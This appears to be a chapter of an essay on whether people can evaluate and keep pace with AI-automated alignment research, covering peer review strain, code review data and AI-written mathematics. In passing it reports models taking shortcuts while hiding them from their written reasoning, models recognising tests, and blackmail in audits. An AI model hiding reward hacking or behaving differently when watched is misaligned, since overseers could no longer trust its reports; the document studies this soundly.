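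Training can make a measure of a model's behaviour misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that was meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose. Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have made the training look much more effective than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

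Results also depend on what a test counts as a failure. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow different sets of written rules, then gave them a version of Betley and colleagues' test for emergent misalignment. None of the models showed egregious misalignment, but between 15% and 40.5% of their answers were subtly misaligned, depending on the type of rules, compared with 1% for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model without this training. The count includes answers that the judge tagged as politically sensitive, which not everyone would call misaligned. A developer could describe the same models as free of misalignment or as substantially misaligned, depending on which answers it counted.

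### The case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people can judge most alignment research about as well as they judge other science. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but further experiments or mathematics can show who is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think about the arguments and discuss them.

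Carlsmith puts experiments like those of Betley and colleagues in the second category, along with biology and physics. He thinks alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can inspect and alter any part of a neural network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Companies also want AI that can do biology and physics, so they have a commercial reason to work out how to judge its research. Carlsmith warns that they might do so too late to help if they automate AI research before the other sciences.

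This convincingly answers anyone who thinks that alignment research in general can't be checked, since other groups could repeat the emergent misalignment experiment. But repetition doesn't reveal every kind of mistake. Suppose one laboratory measures how quickly a brain chemical leaves the gap between two nerve cells, while another measures how quickly the cells reabsorb it, and both think they are measuring reabsorption. Each laboratory will get the same result whenever it repeats its own experiment, but the two results will differ, and someone has to think about what the first experiment really measures to see why. Once someone has suggested the explanation, an experiment can test it, so Carlsmith would still count the dispute as normal science.

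Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about the hardest part. Like them, he describes evaluating conceptual research as a weakness of human judgement, and he counts writing a safety case as partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. They differ on how soon this becomes a problem. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can rely mainly on experiments to build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers, and can do the necessary conceptual work themselves. They could then use that AI to run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research. In Bowkis and colleagues' plan, every new generation of agents needs an overall safety assessment, including the first one to take over much of the research. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can make the first few assessments well enough without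 relying on agents' judgement.

Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers only have to judge the work of a model about as good at alignment research as they are, not that of a superintelligence, and that they should be able to understand what it does because this is their own field. He also lists areas where researchers can already measure progress, for example through automated audits of commercial models or the share of the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training. Elsewhere, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, letting agents optimise for it, and revising it until they find it hard to exploit.

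His main evidence is that models did much better in Anthropic's audits between May and November 2025, which matched other tests and users' impressions. One worry was that the models had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a set of training data that made the model more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If awareness of tests had been the main reason for the good results, they should have got worse.

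Leike calls the audits very imperfect, but the best measure available. He also cites the drop in blackmail and similar behaviour to almost zero, starting with Sonnet 4.5, as a sign that simple remedies work. That evidence now looks weaker, because Kutasov and colleagues later reported that Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios similar to the test. The zeros for Opus 4.5 and later models are more meaningful, because Anthropic did not train those models on such scenarios. Better scores on a measure also don't guarantee real progress, as Wen and colleagues found when they tried one of their agents' methods on a commercial model.

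Leike also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team focused on them for much of 2025. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct answers don't benefit from extra reasoning, so methods that improve a model's reasoning don't help. He describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce.

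### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of this optimism rests on Leike's claim to 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. This is clearly true of formal proofs and of many experiments. An agent might spend weeks finding a method that makes models more honest, and a researcher could then test it in an afternoon.

Results are harder to verify when the checker has to confirm that nothing is missing. If an AI reviewer points out a flaw in a study, a researcher can check whether it is there. If the reviewer reports no flaws, the researcher can only confirm this by examining the whole study again. An overall safety assessment is mostly this second kind of claim, because it depends on nobody having overlooked a way the model could be dangerous.

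Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standards an agent should meet.

People also judge work partly by what they know about how it was produced. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent so much detail. The same alibi would be weak evidence from someone who could. A long, careful paper has been a sign that its authors spent months thinking about the problem. When an agent can write one in a few hours, readers have to rely more on the content.

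### Using AI to help people judge

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. In debate, one of these methods, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The debaters are supposed to narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check. For example, one debater might argue that a new training method makes models honest, and the other that the method only appears to work because the test questions were in the training data. The judge can search the data for the questions without understanding the method.

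Another approach, task decomposition, splits a hard question into easier ones. People or AI systems answer each one, and someone combines the answers. Debate is related, since it also breaks down an argument and examines one part of it.

Bowkis and colleagues say that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much researchers can learn about the next large model from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned one. Breaking a question into parts could still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

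The other obstacle is combining the answers. In the example of the ten papers, ten reviewers could each conclude correctly that their paper doubles the odds of safety. Multiplying their answers would still give 99.9% instead of 90%, because none of them was assigned to look for a shared assumption. A debater might well point out the assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely it is to be false. No single fact would settle that question the way finding the test questions in the training data would.

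Carlsmith also doubts that these methods can make up for every lack of knowledge. He does not expect that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. However, alignment researchers would start with much more relevant knowledge, and at first they would only have to judge work at the level of the best human experts, which should be easier than judging superhuman work.

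Researchers can test such methods on questions whose answers they already know. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results in the field with the help of an AI that has not seen them. He also suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and seeing whether readers who missed them at first can find them with help. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for alignment, in which one agent hides errors in a collection of papers and a team with its own agents tries to find them. This would produce a list of the errors that escape each kind of review, which is badly needed in the debate about undetected errors. However, the exercise would only test for errors that somebody had thought of.

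Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing the amount of evidence that people have to combine. An agent would periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. But if the original papers all contained the same mistake, the new studies could score well by repeating it.

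Simpler improvements might help too, such as choosing and training judges carefully, having experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons, or making agents list their most important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues don't expect these to be enough for the hardest questions, but developers could adopt them now.

### Learning from easier tasks

Developers could also train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the agents' ability generalising to tasks that people can't. In Carlsmith's example, researchers can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that a model trained on levels one and two will also do well on level three.

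The strength of that reason depends on whether the step from two to three resembles the step from one to two. Bowkis and colleagues give an example where it might not. Developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn enough to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't tell whether the training worked unless they have a good way to judge the agent's experiments.

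Some people expect broad training on tasks with checkable answers to produce good judgement in general. Models are already good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models directly on human judgements of writing.

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that training can carry over to quite different tasks, since a model that learned to give good advice also behaved better when it had to act. They could confirm this because they could test how the model acted. Developers could check an agent that writes safety assessments by comparing its judgements with known outcomes for today's models. But if the agent assessed a model more capable than any before it, they would have no outcomes to compare until they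 had deployed that model.

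## Can human review keep up with the volume?

So far, people have not been able to review papers and code as fast as AI helps others produce them. Conferences have limited how much each author may submit, and at least one software company has handed much of its reviewing to AI.

Even when a result is easy to verify, someone needs time to check it. In the earlier queue example, the backlog grew every week, but real reviewers can prevent this by spending less time on each item. A shortage of reviewers' time may therefore lead to careless approval instead of a long wait.

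### More papers per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how scientists' output changed when they began to write with language models, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what machine-written text looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract showed signs of a language model.

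The team then compared each adopter's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted. Adopters' output rose by 36% in a repository for physics, mathematics and related fields, by 53% in one for biology, and by 60% in one for the social sciences. The 36% figure excludes the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89% depending on the repository. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. As with BITNET and campus computers, the tool seems to have helped most when researchers had been slow at the stage it made easier, in this case writing in English.

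The estimated increases may be too high. Authors count as adopters only once they post a paper that sets off the detector, and they are more likely to do so during a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to show causation. But their data end before AI agents could run experiments, so the effect today could be much larger.

The study also suggests that reviewers can no longer rely on complex writing as a quick sign of a paper's quality. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one. The same reversal appeared in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

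Without this shortcut, reviewers have to read more of a weak paper before they can dismiss it, at a time when they have more papers to read. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on the reputations of authors and institutions. But reviewers may also have marked some papers down because they sounded machine-written, in which case the reversal is weaker evidence about the research itself.

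### Do more papers cover more ground?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, studied scientists who use AI in the research itself, for example to find patterns in data. They identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not.

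That comparison probably overstates AI's effect, because someone who writes many papers has more chances to use AI in one of them. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish the cause.

They also used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Samples of AI papers covered a region about 4.6% smaller in diameter than samples of other papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Some of the papers that didn't cite one another were on nearly identical subjects, so their authors may have repeated each other's work without knowing it. A duplicate takes as long to review as a new finding, and a reviewer can recognise it only if they know the other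 paper.

This doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, since AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Most of them also used methods older than language models. There is also evidence against narrowing. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15–40% relative to research on other proteins. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, scientists who adopted language models cited newer and slightly less-cited work than before. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which looked for a loss of diversity in research topics, concludes that the systemic effect of language models is still limited. The evidence that AI increases the number of papers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it narrows research.

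### Conferences and their reviewers

Researchers publish much of their work on AI models, including alignment research, at a few large machine-learning conferences. Submissions to one of them, NeurIPS, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

The table below shows how many reviewers the conferences had. It combines the organisers' own figures for NeurIPS and for the International Conference on Learning Representations, from ICLR (2026), with figures for two others. Those for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) come from Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, and those for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

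| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 21,921 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 |
| ICML 2026 | Over 24,000 | 17,000 |
| AAAI 2026 | Nearly 29,000 | 28,000 (whole programme committee) |

Until then, the number of reviewers had roughly kept pace with submissions. AAAI received about twice as many papers as the year before and tripled its committee. ICLR's reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each.

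Conferences can grow like this because they recruit authors as reviewers. If every paper needs four reviews and every reviewer can write four, a conference needs one reviewer for each paper. A field that doubles its researchers can supply twice as many reviewers. But a researcher who uses AI to submit three papers instead of one creates work for three reviewers and can do the work of only one. Growth in papers per author, which Kusumegi and colleagues measured, therefore strains peer review more than growth in the number of authors.

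New authors add to the strain if they are not yet qualified to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the programme committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review, and the acceptance rate for those it reviewed was about half that of papers by committee members. Its organisers write that AI can now produce something that looks like a paper for people who cannot verify its claims, but that much of the field's growth came before AI could do this.

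For its 2027 conference, ICLR therefore limited each author to 20 papers, and to one if none of the authors is qualified to review. If authors exceed the limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random. The limit of 20 affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than that the year before.

Even so, the conference received about 60,000 submissions, more than in all earlier years combined, according to a social-media post by Hiemstra (2026). The count is unofficial and may include papers that ICLR later removed. If it is roughly right, ICLR would need about 55,000 reviewers to give each paper as much attention as in 2026.

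A stricter limit would make authors choose their best work before anyone else reads it. A company could similarly limit each team of agents to submitting a few results a week for human review. This would help only if agents can tell which of their results are good, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study often misjudged this.

### Invented references and machine-written reviews

In November 2025, ICLR (2025) responded to complaints about machine-written papers and reviews. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model, and they were responsible for whatever it wrote. The organisers then had to find violations in nearly 20,000 papers and more than 75,000 reviews.

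The organisers checked the reviews with two programs that detect machine-written text. If both programs flagged a whole review as machine-written, the organisers told the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers. The area chair then decided whether the review was poor. The organisers didn't penalise reviewers automatically, because the detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might have used AI only to improve the wording.

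ICLR checked the papers with a system that looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. The system often flagged real references, for instance when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English, so at least three people looked at a flagged paper before ICLR rejected it. Whether a cited paper exists is one of the easiest facts in science to verify, yet confirming each case still took time from several senior researchers.

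Some submissions have more obvious problems. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that appear unfinished. Some contain results labeled as placeholders that the authors must replace with real measurements before submission, and others have blanks where results should be. Shah points out that this doesn't prove that the authors used AI or meant to deceive anyone. But it suggests that some authors had not read their own papers carefully, which leaves that work to the reviewers.

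NeurIPS went further in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. It required people to write most of the final text themselves and requested evidence of this for 123 submissions, or 12.7%. Reading that evidence adds to the organisers' work but doesn't help them judge whether a paper is right.

### What happened to code review

Shifts in review are easier to see at software companies, because their systems record every code change and who approved it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer completed per month.

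The company reached the target ten months later. A developer's output rose by only about 12% at first and then kept rising with experience, according to a staggered difference-in-differences estimate. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company did not let a large backlog build up. Instead, it changed what counted as review:

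| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Volume grew 3.1-fold, so the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. People seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, and they left the rest of the extra work to AI or approved it quickly.

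Doing less human review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after a change made with AI, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature. If much of the human review had been unnecessary, the company gained a lot by doing less of it. But He and colleagues warn that these quality measures miss many defects, including code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

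Errors would be even harder to notice in alignment research. When bad code breaks a product, customers complain and developers reverse the change. If a paper wrongly concludes that a training method makes models honest, there may be no visible failure, and other researchers may build on it for months. A company that reviewed its safety research the way this one reviewed its code might therefore also see no drop in quality, even if there was one.

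*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

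| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks as the measure gets closer to finished software. Demirer and colleagues explain this by estimating an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next. This makes the two stronger complements than the research inputs in Jones's data, where the elasticity was about 0.5.

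Demirer and colleagues blame the human stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps, but we can't tell from their data how much of the drop between pull requests and releases is due to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers accepted about the same share of pull requests as before, so review there did not stop the extra code from going into the product. Developers may also put more changes into each release, or may not have enough good ideas for new products. New apps became more common in online stores, but their total use did not rise, so the last limit may have been demand.

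*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, finds that most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote without AI.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could read every submitted paper, which would solve the capacity problem if their judgement were good enough. The best evidence for them comes from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which comments on drafts before submission. ICLR and Google jointly announced the results of a trial with ICML authors (ICLR, 2026). Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because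 of its comments.

Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, an author who spends an hour fixing a proof has presumably confirmed that something was wrong with it. This use also avoids a problem from the previous chapter, that people can easily check a flaw an AI reports but can't easily check its claim that there are none. If authors fix mistakes before submission, reviewers also have fewer papers to read twice. ICLR offered the tool to its authors but did not let reviewers see the comments.

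ICML also randomly assigned reviewers to either a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited help from them. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews were 5.5–7% longer where reviewers could use AI. This suggests that allowing some help does little harm, but 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted in a later survey that they had used a language model anyway, so Dudík could not compare reviews with and without AI. The experiment also did not test replacing reviewers with AI.

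*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which AI models reviewed the same ICLR papers ten times. The most consistent model gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of the papers. This is a strict standard, so the result is less bad than it sounds. A reviewer that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would meet the standard for only about 57% of papers (0.945^10). Consistency also doesn't imply accuracy, since a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would be perfectly consistent but couldn't distinguish good papers from bad ones.

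A more serious objection is that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the paper, and so fail to catch its errors. It isn't yet clear how much their blind spots overlap, but in Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that human experts found in papers written by agents. Human reviewers also have blind spots. Voss reports that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, found more than 50 invented claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had missed.

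The important measure is therefore how often an AI and a person miss the same errors. Researchers could estimate this by taking errors discovered after review and recording whether the AI, the person or both had missed them. Chan and colleagues have proposed that AI companies do something similar by comparing the defects they discover with how much human and automated review each one had received.

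ICLR's organisers say reviewers judge both whether a paper is correct and whether it is important, and that judging importance is entirely subjective. An AI reviewer could take over much of the checking for correctness and leave people more time to judge importance. But people would still have to choose among the correct papers, and agents would produce more of those too.

### Review inside AI companies

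Peer review covers only part of alignment research. *Nature*'s reviewers read the emergent misalignment paper, and both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test had been submitted to NeurIPS. But researchers choose what to submit, and no journal reviews a company's decision to change how it trains a model or to release one. Journals would also be too slow. *Nature* took seven months over the emergent misalignment paper, while Chen and colleagues' agents spent at most 48 hours searching for a remedy for each failure.

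Inside a company, colleagues have to do much of the review, and they may be doing less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task after a general request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result.

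None of this measures how often people at these companies read what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues therefore analysed leading open-source AI projects, whose records are public. Developers on these projects produced more code than before, but human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Companies may review code more carefully than open-source projects do, or less carefully because they are in a hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how often people intervene in agents' work, but neither has set a level at which it would slow down.

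Leike thinks alignment research is still fairly easy to oversee because people can understand what models produce. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume could overwhelm people long before the content becomes too difficult for experts. The two views are compatible because a researcher may be able to understand each of 500 reports but not have time to read them all.

Outsiders can also check a company's work. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether the right procedures exist, not whether research results are correct. A voluntary standard for independent evaluators covers access to a company's models, data and documents, but not to its code or development process. The most thorough proposal that Bodkin and colleagues describe would let auditors spend months inside a company and interview its staff. Such auditors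 could judge how well a company reviews its research, but not review every result.

Reviewers could examine a random sample, so their work would not have to grow with the number of results. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results and reviewers study 50 of them in depth. If they find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all the results contain one. Bodkin and colleagues favour sampling for this reason. But that could still leave nearly 60 flawed results, and a safety assessment might depend on one of them, so reviewers would also have to read in full every result on which the assessment relies heavily.

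## Does research have to wait for people to understand it?

Research has to wait for people only when a person has to make the next decision, and people can often decide well without understanding everything. In alignment research, the wait matters most when someone has to decide whether to deploy a new model.

People might need to understand a result to choose the next research step or to take responsibility for a decision based on it. In some fields, such as pure mathematics, many researchers also see understanding as the purpose of the work.

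### Choosing the next step

When a program scores each attempt, nobody has to understand why a method works before agents try the next one. Wen and colleagues' agents improved their score this way for five days. People matter more when agents have no score to help them choose a direction. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests.

The delay depends on how often AI agents wait for people to catch up. Suppose an experiment takes half an hour, and a person is always on duty but needs an hour to understand the latest results. Agents that never wait can run 48 experiments a day. If they wait after every experiment, they can run 16, but if they wait only after every tenth, they can run 40. However, they may then spend five hours on a mistake before anyone notices. Ten mistaken experiments waste little computing if each uses one chip for half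 an hour, but a lot if each uses thousands of chips for a week.

Someone also has to direct the research as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks that people judge badly, because it means deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research covers enough ground. They liken people's eventual role to that of a funding body, which can support a project without following the details, partly because it can consult other experts. But they expect agents to write safety assessments that increasingly use concepts unfamiliar to people, and then there may be no human experts to consult.

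Understanding a result can also suggest the next question. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) gives the example of Roger Apéry's proof that the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … is irrational. The proof has inspired Calegari for over 30 years because it hints at a deeper connection between two areas of mathematics, rather than because of its conclusion. Someone who knew only that the proof was correct would have missed that hint.

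AI may learn to find such questions too. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a report in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences predicts that human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions. But the Academy represents mathematicians, and AI has recently proved many such forecasts wrong.

### The burden of knowledge

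Each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). New researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly, which means they need teammates who know the rest.

Jones found all three signs of this in data on inventors. Over time, the average inventor was older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in a team. Inventors also specialised more and worked in teams more often in fields with more to learn, but their age at first invention hardly differed between fields. Inventors in the more demanding fields seem to have learned a smaller part of the subject instead of studying for longer.

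The trends over time have other possible causes. Easier communication can make teams larger by itself, as the BITNET studies found, and competition for jobs can lengthen training. The differences between fields are better evidence for Jones's explanation, since easier communication should have reached most fields at about the same time.

It is less certain that the burden also explains slower progress. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* compares research to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating as much as it should. The car may be going uphill, but its engine may also be wearing out, just as scientific institutions may be wasting their extra money.

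This burden mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because each new copy starts with the same knowledge as the last. The burden therefore limits the parts of research that people keep doing themselves.

AI tutors could make those parts faster. If a researcher spends the first eight years of a 40-year career in training, a tutor that halves the training adds four years to the remaining 32, or about 13% more time for research. The larger gain may come from helping people work outside their specialty. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes using language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and starting on ideas that had been in his notes for years. He asks two or three other models to find flaws in a promising argument, then reads it critically himself, because the models' errors are not independent. This is one mathematician's experience, so it doesn't show how much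 faster people learn with AI help.

Summaries let people cover more research, but agents may increase the amount to cover even faster. Suppose a researcher can absorb 100 of the 200 results their field produces each year. If tutors and summaries triple what the researcher can absorb, while agents multiply the field's output by ten, the researcher's share falls from half to 15%, or 300 results out of 2,000. This may do no harm if the other 85% matter little to the researcher's decisions, but someone or something has to choose the right 15%.

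### More mathematics than anyone can absorb

Mathematicians already face this problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

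A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand it. Calegari calls the papers "atrociously written", though he thinks they contain some tremendous ideas. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in a passage quoted on social media by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

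In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these papers once they understood them. But understanding them could take a long time. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year studying one important set of ideas from an AI system, with help from AI. If only one in ten of the 372 results needed a year of a group's time, the total would be about 37 years of work for one group.

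### The mathematicians' declaration

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published a month before the release, contains a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

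The signatories say that understanding normally follows a solution. Mathematicians discuss the new proof, give talks about it and simplify it until a student can learn it from a textbook. When companies rush to announce results, nobody has time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The signatories fear that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had expressed the underlying view in June, when Universiteit Leiden (2026) quoted him on an earlier declaration: "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics."

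More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week, but several mathematicians at least partly disagreed with it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but not that understanding is the one right priority. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others see it the other way round. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds.

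The mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts published two more replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions rewarded. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand, and that machine-made proofs only add to the number of such theorems.

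Others argue that people can still choose to understand. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Litt, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), thinks human understanding can deepen even as new mathematics depends on it less. In his earlier *The End of Mathematics* (2026), he tells a story in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become far better than people at mathematics. He blames badly designed institutions for this, and stresses that he is not predicting it.

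Calegari cites a precedent from 1983, when Daniel Gorenstein announced that mathematicians had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The announcement was premature, since one case took another two decades. But because the famous problem seemed solved, many people lost interest in the subject, although important questions remained. Calegari thinks the OpenAI results now need people like Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who went back and worked on a revised proof. Calegari also thinks universities should reward such work when they hire.

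Alignment research is closer to the problem-solving end of Gowers's spectrum. A developer that could be sure its model was safe without understanding why would have achieved its main goal. Even interpretability researchers want to understand models largely so that people can predict and correct their behaviour. So the argument that understanding is the purpose of research gives little reason to slow down automated alignment research. A more relevant concern is the mathematicians' practical worry that people who only collect answers may become worse at asking questions and judging new work.

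### Keeping research readable

Wen and colleagues call most of their agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but describe a few as "alien". One of the more complicated methods, which recovered 93% of the performance gap, searched the strong model's internals for a pattern that tracked the truth. It then used that pattern to choose training examples, adjusted the model by trial and error, and combined the answers of 16 trained versions.

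The researchers worried that the agents would raise their scores by adding more and more tricks, so they tracked the length of each method's code and outline, and had Claude rate the code's complexity. Complexity rose with the scores at first, then barely changed as the scores kept rising. On this problem, at least, better methods did not keep getting harder to read.

In Anthropic's August study, agents wrote a short paper before testing each method. This kept them from inventing a story to fit the result, and gave people something easier to read than code. But a paper written before the test can only explain why the agent expected the method to work, not why it worked. Reading all 1,601 papers would also take one person about 267 hours, at ten minutes per paper.

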